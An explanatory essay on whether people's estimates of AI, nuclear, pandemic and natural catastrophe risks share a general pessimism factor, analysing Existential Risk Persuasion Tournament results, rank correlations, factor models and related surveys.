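# A general pessimism factor in people's estimates of catastrophic risks

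## What would it mean for estimates of different catastrophes to share a factor?

Two people who disagree about the danger from artificial intelligence can disagree about AI alone or about every danger. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If their figures for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids match, their dispute is about AI. If the first researcher's figures for those dangers are also far higher, the dispute about AI looks like part of a wider disagreement. A published AI figure alone does not show which is the case.

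The general pessimism factor is a single hypothesised disposition that raises or lowers all of a person's catastrophe estimates together. "Shared factor" is the neutral statistical term for whatever makes a person's estimates of different risks move together, whether bias, knowledge or habit. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants with higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapon use.

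### What the forecasters estimated

The tournament asked about disasters of two sizes. One, a catastrophe, is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or about 800 million of today's roughly eight billion. For each cause, participants gave the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

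The XPT defines extinction as humans dying out or their number falling below 5,000. In the results Rose Hadshar published with the institute, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is 2.13%, while their median for AI-caused extinction is 0.38%. Comparing two people's estimates of "the risk from AI" therefore requires knowing which threshold each person used.

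A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. A domain expert is someone the organisers recruited for their knowledge of AI, nuclear, biological, climate or general existential risk. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. In the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call superforecasters "generalists" and domain experts "specialists". In tables on a single danger, "domain experts" usually means only the specialists in that danger. Hadshar's AI figures for domain experts, for example, come from the AI specialists alone.

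### Ratios, logarithms and ranks

The superforecasters' median estimates alone range from 0.0001% for extinction by AI before 2030 to 9.05% for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, a factor of about 90,000. Percentage points are a poor way to compare estimates across such a range. Raising an estimate from 10% to 12% adds two points and hardly changes anyone's picture of the world, while raising one from 0.001% to 0.1% adds less than a tenth of a point but means judging the event a hundred times likelier.

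Ratios treat such steps more sensibly, and logarithms turn ratios into distances. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10% becomes −1, 1% becomes −2 and 0.1% becomes −3, so each tenfold difference (an "order of magnitude") has the same length. But zero has no logarithm, so a forecast of exactly zero has no place on the scale. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that seven of 163 forecasters gave AI extinction a chance of exactly zero, and it leaves such answers out of its aggregates. This removes the most optimistic people in the sample, which is a drawback in a study of optimism and pessimism.

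Rank correlation avoids the problem by using only the order of the estimates, not their sizes. It runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two lists put people in the same order, −1 means they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means the order on one list gives no guide to the order on the other. Here are the chances that five invented forecasters give to a catastrophe by 2100, with each person's rank on the risk in brackets.

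| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% (1) | 10% (1) | 0.5% (1) |
| Boris | 10% (2) | 2% (3) | 0.005% (4) |
| Carla | 3% (3) | 5% (2) | 0.1% (2) |
| David | 0.5% (4) | 0.2% (5) | 0.02% (3) |
| Elena | 0.01% (5) | 1% (4) | 0.001% (5) |

When no two people tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of people and d is the gap between a person's two ranks. For AI and nuclear war the gaps are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same sum gives 0.7 for AI and natural causes, and 0.7 for nuclear war and natural causes.

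Anna and Boris give nearly the same estimate for AI, but Anna's estimate for natural causes is a hundred times Boris's. Her estimates are all high, whereas he is mostly worried about AI. A newspaper that quoted only their AI estimates could present them as equally worried.

The table also shows why the ordinary correlation coefficient, which works on the sizes of the numbers, is risky with raw percentages. For AI and natural causes it comes to about 0.67. Take Anna out and it drops to about −0.10, because her 0.5% was so much larger than the other figures in its column that it supplied nearly all of the result. The rank correlation also falls without her, from 0.7 to 0.4, but it keeps its sign. (Five people are far too few for a real study in any case. If their orders on two risks were unrelated, chance would still produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.)

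### The one-factor model

Three positive correlations suggest a simple description: each person has a general level, and each estimate reflects that level plus something particular to the risk. Psychologists have used models of this form for more than a century. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist after whom the rank correlation above is named, proposed in 1904 that scores on quite different mental tests all reflect one general factor. Applied to risk estimates, the model reads:

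log estimate of person i for risk j = typical level of risk j + loading of risk j × shared level of person i + remainder

Each risk has a *typical level*, which is the same for all forecasters. It is higher for a nuclear catastrophe than for an asteroid strike because nearly everyone thinks a nuclear catastrophe is more likely. The *shared level* varies from person to person and applies to all of a person's estimates. It is zero for someone average in the sample, positive for someone whose estimates are generally high and negative for someone whose estimates are generally low. The *loading* measures how strongly estimates of a given risk respond to the shared level. The *remainder* covers everything else that affects an estimate, such as Boris's particular views about AI or a slip in entering a number.

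Some figures make this concrete. Let the typical estimate be 2% for AI, with a loading of 1, and 0.05% for natural causes, with a loading of 0.5. A person whose shared level is 0.5 should then give AI about 3.2 times the typical figure (10 to the power 0.5), which is roughly 6.3%. For natural causes the multiplier is only about 1.8, and the estimate comes to 0.09%. If this person in fact answers 12.6% for AI, the remainder is a further factor of two that the general level does not account for. (Plain logarithms misbehave for large probabilities, since multiplying 20% by ten gives an impossible 200%. Analysts can use the logarithm of the odds instead, which for small chances is almost the same thing.)

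The model predicts that the correlation between log estimates of two risks is the product of their loadings. This assumes that the log estimates and the shared level are all scaled to have a spread of one, and that the remainders for different risks are unrelated. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72. Three risks give almost no test of this prediction, because three loadings can usually be adjusted to fit three correlations. Loadings of about 0.89, 0.89 and 0.78 reproduce the three figures from the invented table. Four risks give six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. One likely cause of failure is a direct link between two risks. If some forecasters think that AI will help people to build pathogens and others do not, their AI and biological estimates will move together more than the general level predicts.

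### What the model leaves open

The shared level in the equation need not be pessimism. Three samples of forecasters could produce the same table of correlations for different reasons. In the first, people differ in temperament, and the gloomier ones give higher estimates for every catastrophe. In the second, people have the same temperament but differ in what they know, perhaps about how badly modern food supplies would cope with a large shock, and that knowledge properly changes their estimate of every disaster that could cause a famine. In the third, people agree on everything except numbers: they all think each catastrophe is "very unlikely", but some write that as 1% and others as one in a million. Bias, knowledge and number habits all enter the equation through the shared level, and the correlations depend only on the loadings and on how widely people's levels vary.

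The model also can't show whose estimates are right, because its zero point is the sample average rather than the truth. If every forecaster's estimates for every catastrophe were ten times higher, the typical levels would rise by one order of magnitude, but the loadings, the shared levels and the correlations would stay the same. A strong shared factor could therefore appear whether the pessimists' estimates are too high, the optimists' are too low, or the average itself is far off.

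A correlation between estimates of different catastrophes does not by itself imply that anyone is biased, since a difference in relevant knowledge or in the handling of small numbers would also produce it. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy takes the correlation between XPT estimates of AI risk and of natural disasters to imply that either the domain experts are systematically too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and he gives separate reasons for thinking the experts are the ones who are wrong.

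### People's estimates and the events themselves

"The risks are correlated" can mean that people's estimates are correlated or that the events themselves are. Estimates are correlated if people who give high figures for one danger tend to give high figures for another, which can be measured by comparing forecasters. Events are correlated if one disaster happening makes another more or less likely, and measuring this would require comparing possible futures.

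A link between two catastrophes is different from a correlation between people's estimates of them, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a hundred forecasters all believe that a nuclear war would sharply raise the chance of a deadly pandemic, and all give the same two probabilities. Their estimates don't vary, so there is no correlation between them, even though the forecasters consider the events strongly linked. Conversely, the government mistakes that could start a nuclear war would not make a supervolcano erupt, but people who give high probabilities for nuclear war may also give high probabilities for a supervolcanic eruption.

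If forecasters disagree about something that drives several dangers, such as the pace of AI progress, that disagreement will push each forecaster's estimates for all of those dangers up or down together. The most informative comparisons are therefore between AI and hazards to which it has no plausible connection. Clancy does not find it surprising that AI and biological estimates rise together, and puts more weight on the XPT's question about "non-anthropogenic" causes, such as asteroids, comets, solar flares and supervolcanoes.

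### Correlations that arise by construction

The way a comparison is set up can also produce a correlation, without any shared disposition, knowledge or habit. In the part-whole trap, a person's estimate of total catastrophic risk includes their estimate of AI risk, so the two rise together automatically. Suppose forecasters' AI estimates are unrelated to their estimates for all other dangers, and the total is the simple sum. If the AI estimates and the other estimates vary equally widely, the correlation between AI and the total is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the AI estimates vary three times as widely, it is about 0.95. Either correlation could be mistaken for strong evidence of general pessimism, but both arise only because the total includes the AI estimate.

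Estimates of total risk and AI risk overlap even when forecasters are asked for them separately. As Hadshar notes, the XPT asked for total catastrophic risk as its own question instead of adding up the answers on individual dangers. But a consistent forecaster who gives AI 12% must still give all causes together at least 12%. Estimates of AI catastrophe and AI extinction also overlap, since nearly any path to extinction passes through a catastrophe, so a correlation between people's answers to the two is little evidence about their general outlook. Comparing AI with dangers that exclude it, such as nuclear war or asteroids, avoids this problem.

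Pooling two groups with different averages can also create a correlation. Suppose four superforecasters give AI either 0.1% or 1% and natural causes either 0.001% or 0.01%, with each of the four possible combinations occurring once. Now add four domain experts whose estimates are ten times higher, with 1% or 10% for AI and 0.01% or 0.1% for natural causes, and again each combination occurs once. On a log scale, the correlation is zero within each group but 0.5 across all eight people, entirely because of the gap between the groups.

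This problem could affect the XPT, because its two groups gave different estimates. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, against 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists (a movement in which existential risk is a prominent concern), according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a comment beneath the institute's announcement. A gap between the groups could therefore reflect who signed up, and one group could give higher estimates for every risk even if, within each group, people's worry about AI was unrelated to their views on asteroids.

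Clancy compares the third of respondents most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, finds that they also differ on natural disasters, and from this draws a conclusion about experts and superforecasters. If experts make up most of the concerned third, the comparison may only restate the difference between experts and superforecasters. A correlation computed separately within each group would be much better evidence that the pattern holds among individuals and not only between the two groups.

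## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was set up to study persuasion and long-range forecasting. One of its several findings was that people's estimates of different dangers were correlated. How much weight this finding deserves depends on who took part, what they were paid for and which questions they answered.

### The participants

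Most accounts, including Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, divide the 169 participants into 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's posts on AI give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers are almost certainly swapped. Williams reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament, so there must have been more than 80. The dropout rates also support the first split. *Deep Analysis*, the AI model Claude's unverified comparison of the tournament paper's two versions, quotes a footnote from the journal article according to which 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, 19% and 51% dropped out, the same rates that a commenter cites beneath the institute's announcement. With the numbers swapped, the rates would be 10% and 56%.

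The institute found its superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. It recruited experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Of the 14 people the organisers classed as experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

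### Four months of argument

In the first of the four stages, participants forecast alone. The organisers later put them into teams to compare forecasts, debate them and revise them. Each team wrote a wiki page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. The format draws heavily on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. However, XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. In a passage quoted in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues concede that this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily in private.

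It is difficult to reward people for accuracy when a question won't be resolved until 2100. For questions running past 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards intersubjective accuracy, or how well a participant predicts other participants' forecasts. Suppose someone puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 15% but expects the median superforecaster to answer 4%. She enters both figures, and her score depends on how close 4% is to the actual median. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Neither reward depends directly on whether her own 15% is right, so the long-range estimates in the XPT depend mostly on participants' willingness to think hard about them.

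Many participants did think hard about their forecasts, though the format required patience. In a comment on the announcement, one recalled that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that team-mates often took more than a week to reply. Others remembered team-mates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Random errors like this weaken correlations, whereas a habit of entering the same round number for every question would strengthen them.

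Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This makes one artificial explanation for a shared pessimism factor less likely. If teams had talked their members into a common outlook, with high estimates for every risk in one team and low estimates for every risk in another, the estimates would have become correlated because of the teams. People whose views hardly changed cannot have picked up much of their outlook from their team.

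### The questions about pathogens

The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas while explaining their forecasts. They asked these questions in one survey before the tournament and another after it, and did not ask for reasons. The main tournament asked about a less severe outcome, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

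All 89 superforecasters and 14 biological-risk experts answered the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven experts answered the last. Between the two surveys, the median probability of extinction by a natural pathogen fell by about an order of magnitude in both groups. The superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by as much, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams also finds these changes among the people who answered both surveys, so dropout does not explain them. The medians for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude.

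Months of debate hardly changed the group's AI estimates, yet it cut some of its pathogen estimates roughly tenfold on questions it never formally discussed. Participants may have learned something relevant from the milder pathogen question. People may also hold very small probabilities loosely, so that the same person writes 0.1% in June and 0.01% in October without feeling any change of mind. Either way, a ratio between two tiny medians is less reliable than a ratio between 12% and 2%.

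### "Highly correlated across topics"

The Forecasting Research Institute announced that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics", but neither the announcement nor the journal article's abstract includes a correlation coefficient or factor analysis. This is a serious gap because "highly" could mean anything from a moderate tendency to near-identity, and the difference matters for interpreting estimates of AI risk.

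In the one-factor model, if AI and nuclear estimates have equal loadings on the shared level, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation in each that comes from that level. At a correlation of 0.4, the shared level accounts for 40% of the variation in people's AI estimates (on the log scale). The other 60% comes from the AI-specific part, which is what remains of a person's AI estimate after removing the level common to all their risk estimates. At a correlation of 0.9, the AI-specific part accounts for only 10%, so asking people about AI would add little to what we could learn by asking them about nuclear war.

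A second result in the announcement indirectly supports the correlation. Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction "from all sources", as we would expect if a shared factor affected their estimates of every risk. This pattern appeared separately among experts and among superforecasters, so the difference between the two groups did not create it.

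This doesn't necessarily mean that the people with low estimates understood the dangers better. Many people assume that others think roughly as they do. Most answers in the tournament were low, so anyone with high estimates who made that assumption would have scored poorly at predicting the others' answers. Karger and colleagues did find that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts.

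They also found that these proponents were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. Similarly, the tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter beneath the announcement, says that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. This is evidence against the simplest form of general pessimism, in which a person leans towards the dramatic answer whatever the question. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are at less risk of embarrassing feedback. But the short-run questions may also have been poor tests of outlook, because someone who expects civilisation to end in 2080 can still have ordinary views about subjects like solar panels. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions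 with known outcomes, whose subjects include renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks.

### The medians for 2100

The medians show where the two groups differed. The "ratio" below is the expert median divided by the superforecaster median. Expert figures for a single danger again come from specialists in that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
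|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.63% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
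| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |

The institute says that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. By that measure, AI has the largest gap of any individual danger, for both catastrophe and extinction. But a gap in percentage points can't exceed the larger of the two estimates. The experts gave nuclear extinction only a 0.55% chance, so the gap would have been only 0.55 points even if the superforecasters had called it impossible. AI had much more room for a large gap because the experts gave it higher probabilities.

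The ratios between the two groups' estimates, however, are similar for AI and nuclear risk. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear risk. That difference is too small to be meaningful. A commenter on the announcement noted that the top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from any cause was twice the bottom, and for the experts it was three times. The ratios for AI and nuclear risk are unlikely to be more precise, since the medians for individual dangers come from fewer experts.

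The two groups also nearly agree on how the risks of extinction from AI and nuclear war compare. Superforecasters thought AI was about 5.1 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and experts thought it was about 5.5 times as likely. For these two risks, the groups disagree almost entirely about how high both probabilities are.

For catastrophe, the disagreement over AI stands out more. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. The announcement does not give the experts' nuclear median, but in its ranking the gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI, at 9.9 percentage points. The experts' median for nuclear catastrophe must then be below about 14%, which is less than 3.5 times the superforecasters' figure, compared with 5.6 times for AI. AI specialists therefore seem to have disagreed with the superforecasters about AI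 catastrophe in particular, on top of whatever separated experts and superforecasters in general.

Percentage points are still the right unit for some purposes. If the experts are right about AI catastrophe and the superforecasters are wrong, the risk is about ten percentage points higher than the superforecasters estimated, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about that difference.

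### Where the groups agreed

A uniform gap between experts and superforecasters would have fit the idea of a general pessimism factor. On four of the five extinction questions, the experts' estimates were 5.6 to 7.9 times the superforecasters'. For engineered pathogens, the ratio was 100. However, that ratio is based on seven experts, and superforecasters cut their estimate tenfold between the surveys, which implies that the ratio was nearer ten before the tournament.

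The pattern is less consistent in the catastrophe rows, where experts gave a natural-pathogen catastrophe a slightly lower chance than superforecasters did. Most teams started from past epidemics, commonly estimating a 0.3% to 0.35% chance per year that a pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, which comes to 20% or more over the rest of the century. They then adjusted downwards for vaccines and better medicine. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the same pattern across other risks. Experts and superforecasters reached similar results where clear past data existed, for instance on global warming, but differed on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. If that is right, the shared factor matters most where people have no record to start from.

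The biological-risk experts were not consistently more pessimistic about particular events either. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, while superforecasters expected two. But they expected fewer laboratory escapes on that scale (0.5 against 0.68), and their median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, while the superforecasters' medians were slightly above zero. These forecasts make it hard to explain why the experts' estimate of extinction risk was a hundred times higher. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the steps leading there, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If people do estimate the overall risk separately from the steps, a general outlook could influence their estimates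 more.

Much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters was about how deadly a disaster would become once it began. For engineered pathogens, dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of an event killing over 1% of humanity gives a rough estimate of the chance that such an event would end in extinction. The estimate is about one in ten for the experts and one in 400 for the superforecasters.

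### What the difference between the groups can explain

The table cannot establish a shared factor among individuals because different people supplied the expert figures in different rows, with AI specialists in one and nuclear specialists in another. The ratios could look much the same if each kind of specialist worried only about their own subject. The announcement's statement about correlation is better evidence because it concerns the same participants across topics, but it pools experts and superforecasters.

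How much correlation could pooling create on its own? Take two groups of equal size, with no correlation inside either, the same gap between their averages on both risks, and the same spread of opinion within each. On the log scale, the correlation across everyone is

correlation = (g²/4) / (s² + g²/4),

where g is the gap between the groups and s is the standard deviation within each group, both in orders of magnitude. An eightfold gap makes g about 0.9. If s is 1, so that about two-thirds of a group's members lie within a factor of ten of its middle, the correlation is only 0.17. If opinions are much more tightly bunched and s is 0.5, it rises to 0.45.

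The wide spread looks closer to the truth. Superforecasters' first-stage estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, and their final median was 0.0001%. The calculation is rough, because opinions may have been less scattered for 2100 and the gap between *all* the experts and the superforecasters may differ from the gap for AI specialists. Still, it suggests that pooling alone is unlikely to make the estimates "highly" correlated. Some of the pattern probably holds within the groups, but we can't tell how much without separate coefficients.

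### Requests for more statistics

Reviewers asked for this kind of analysis. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two on the tournament paper. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) appeared on 29 July, and the second evaluation followed on 1 August. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators wanted the data shared. They also objected that the paper performed no statistical inference, that its confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, and that it did not estimate "dependence measures", which include correlation coefficients. They also raised concerns about dropouts and the risk that seeing earlier published forecasts had anchored participants' answers.

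*Deep Analysis* is a weak source for these points, being machine-written and unchecked. By its account, the 2025 journal version added a statement on data availability and links to replication files, but no dependence measures and no new inference. (It also credits the 2023 version with some discussion of correlations, including warnings about outliers, which fits the trouble that a single high forecaster can cause.)

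The Forecasting Research Institute has publicly released raw forecasts and the code behind the tournament report, *xpt-lib*. An analyst could use these to compute the missing rank correlations, between AI and nuclear war and between AI and natural disasters, separately for superforecasters and experts.

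## Has the same pattern been found outside the tournament?

Many other surveys ask people about dangers, so researchers can look for the pattern without the XPT's raw data. However, most of the surveys that cover AI cover no other danger. If people who fear that AI will take jobs also fear AI weapons, that shows only that worries about AI are correlated with each other. Evidence of general pessimism has to come from questions about dangers unrelated to AI, such as supervolcanoes. Someone who fears everything about AI but no other hazard would strengthen the correlation among AI worries and weaken the correlation between those worries and worries about other dangers.

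### Worries about different AI harms

There is good evidence that people's worries about different AI harms are correlated. *Study Report*, an article by Travis M. for the reasoning website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 people in the US rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI. The harms ranged from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. Participants saw them one at a time in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned".

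Travis M. then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between many ratings. The first factor accounted for about 50% of the variance, far more than any other. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48.

The factor analysis and the correlations are nearly the same fact, though Travis M. presents them as separate tests. If all 16 ratings correlated with each other at 0.48, the largest component would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16 of the variance, or 51%. Some of the correlation also comes from overlapping items in the list, such as AI misinformation and AI scams, or inequality and concentration of power.

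Age, politics, income, religiosity and eight other characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences in participants' average concern, and self-reported knowledge of AI was unrelated to it. But only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to show whether experts who worry more about one risk also tend to worry more about others.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences with those of 396 registered US voters, all surveyed in October 2023. Participants used one slider to say how likely each of 18 harms was within "a decade or two", and another to say how severe it would be. Some of the harms, such as a terrorist attack with biological weapons or a war between the US and China, resemble the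 XPT's non-AI risks, but in every question AI was part of the cause.

The researchers looked for groups of risks whose ratings correlated above 0.5, which they called clusters. In the likelihood ratings, experts and voters shared clusters for misuse, for damage to information and for catastrophic risks. Voters had several more. For example, their ratings of geopolitical risks and of a financial meltdown both rose with their ratings of misuse and of catastrophe. Experts had few clusters that voters lacked.

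Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that voters commonly link these dangers, while experts consider them more independent, but this doesn't follow from the correlations alone. Voters' answers could cluster simply because some voters set every slider high and others set every slider low, even if none of them had an opinion about how a terrorist attack might lead to a financial crash. So the extra clusters are at least as good a sign that a general level of worry about AI affects voters' answers more than experts'. This would make sense if experts had more distinct views about each harm.

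I would not lean on the size of the difference, though.

With a cutoff of 0.5, a pair of risks that correlates at 0.51 among voters and 0.49 among experts counts as a cluster for voters only. With 118 experts, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.62, so chance could easily move some pairs across the cutoff. The severity ratings don't show the same contrast between voters and experts either. The correlation between the rated severity of an AI takeover of government and of a collapse of civilisation was 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters.

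### Surveys that cover several dangers

To test whether people's views of AI risk correlate with their views of unrelated hazards, a survey has to ask the same people about both. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers a nearly ideal list: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. If each respondent rated all six, the rank correlation between the AI and supervolcano ratings would be the general-public counterpart to the XPT result on natural disasters.

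Other surveys cover the relevant dangers but use a format that hides the pattern. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids and 9% AI. Elsey and Moss also checked which answers tended to occur together. Anyone who names one danger has fewer choices left for the others, so the format pushes all the correlations below zero. Elsey and Moss corrected for this in two ways, one of which compared the real answers with 1,000 reshuffled versions of the data.

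After these corrections, people who named nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to name cosmic events as well. Elsey and Moss speculate that both appeal to people who picture extinction as sudden and dramatic, but they warn against reading much into it. No correction could have revealed general pessimism, because people gave three answers whether they thought several causes were each likely to end humanity or thought extinction was almost impossible, and the survey did not ask how likely any of the answers was.

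A study of Americans from several religious groups measured their beliefs about the end of the world and then, as PsyPost reports, randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk. Nobody rated both nuclear war and AI, so the study can't show whether those ratings are correlated. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* does report strong links between end-of-world beliefs and people's perceptions of climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and emerging technologies, so one set of beliefs relates to views of very different dangers. But the beliefs have five dimensions, including how soon the end will come and whether humans will cause it, and these may not all affect a person's view of every danger in the same direction.

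### General risk sensitivity

Psychologists were studying the tendency to rate all hazards high or all hazards low long before the XPT. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish researcher on risk perception, called it general risk sensitivity. "Some people are worried about virtually all risks, others about almost none," he wrote in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, published in Times Higher Education. He used general risk sensitivity, attitude to nuclear power and specific fear of radiation to explain how people perceive the risk from nuclear waste.

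Sjöberg measured general risk sensitivity as a person's average rating of several risks that did not involve radiation. The average excludes the risk he wanted to explain, so the two can't correlate just because one contains the other. The same method would work for AI. Researchers could average each person's estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters, and see how well the average predicts their AI estimate.

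He also explained why much of the older research is little help in finding such a tendency. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, reviews a well-known model that explains perceived risk by how new a hazard is and how much dread it causes. The model seemed to explain 60% or more of the variance, but its creators had first averaged each hazard's ratings across people. With individual ratings, it explains about 20%. Averages can show that people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they remove the differences between people, and a general pessimism factor consists entirely of such differences.

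In *Measuring Subjective Risk Perception as a Latent Construct*, a manuscript written before peer review, Saal and Puustinen (2023) analysed individual ratings from a survey of 3,050 Finnish adults in the autumn of 2020. Respondents rated how likely they thought they were to experience each of 14 hazards in their own lives, from 1 ("unlikely") to 4 ("likely"). One factor accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and every hazard loaded positively on it.

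| Hazard | Loading | Share of variation from the general level |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.723 | 52% |
| Traffic accident | 0.713 | 51% |
| Nuclear power disaster | 0.613 | 38% |
| Pandemic | 0.583 | 34% |
| War against Finland | 0.562 | 32% |
| Extreme weather | 0.523 | 27% |

The right-hand column is the square of the loading. For the four large-scale hazards, the general level accounts for roughly a third of the differences between people, and the rest is specific to the hazard or noise. The loadings imply moderate correlations between hazards with little obvious connection: 0.33 between war and a pandemic, and 0.29 between war and extreme weather. The list of hazards did not include AI.

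Part of the Finnish factor may come from acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree or choose high numbers whatever the question. Saal and Puustinen tested for this by adding a second factor and checking whether all the hazards loaded on it positively. Fire had a loading of −0.417 and hybrid threats one of +0.556, so they concluded that acquiescence was not a major concern. The test is weak because a high number meant more danger in all 14 questions, so a habit of choosing high numbers would raise every rating together and could end up in the main factor. Including questions where a high number meant safety would have helped to separate acquiescence from pessimism.

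Sjöberg notes that most studies find trust explains only about 10% of the variance in perceived risk. Michael Siegrist found a much stronger relationship, apparently because he measured trust and risk with the same kind of attitude questions. The Clearer Thinking study used one scale for all its ratings, so its average correlation of 0.48 is probably somewhat inflated too.

Estimates of the effect also depend on what researchers count as risk sensitivity. Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman (2024), in *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, list risk sensitivity among several traits that earlier studies found to correlate only weakly with risk perceptions. The Finnish result looks stronger partly because the researchers derived the factor from the same ratings it describes, instead of measuring a trait separately and testing how well it predicts those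 ratings.

### The LEAP panel

Experts have given probabilities for AI and for total catastrophic risk in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians, which depend on how fast AI advances by 2030:

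| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. To find AI's share, the institute divided each respondent's AI estimate by their total estimate and took the median. It therefore has the paired answers needed to calculate a correlation, but its post reports only medians.

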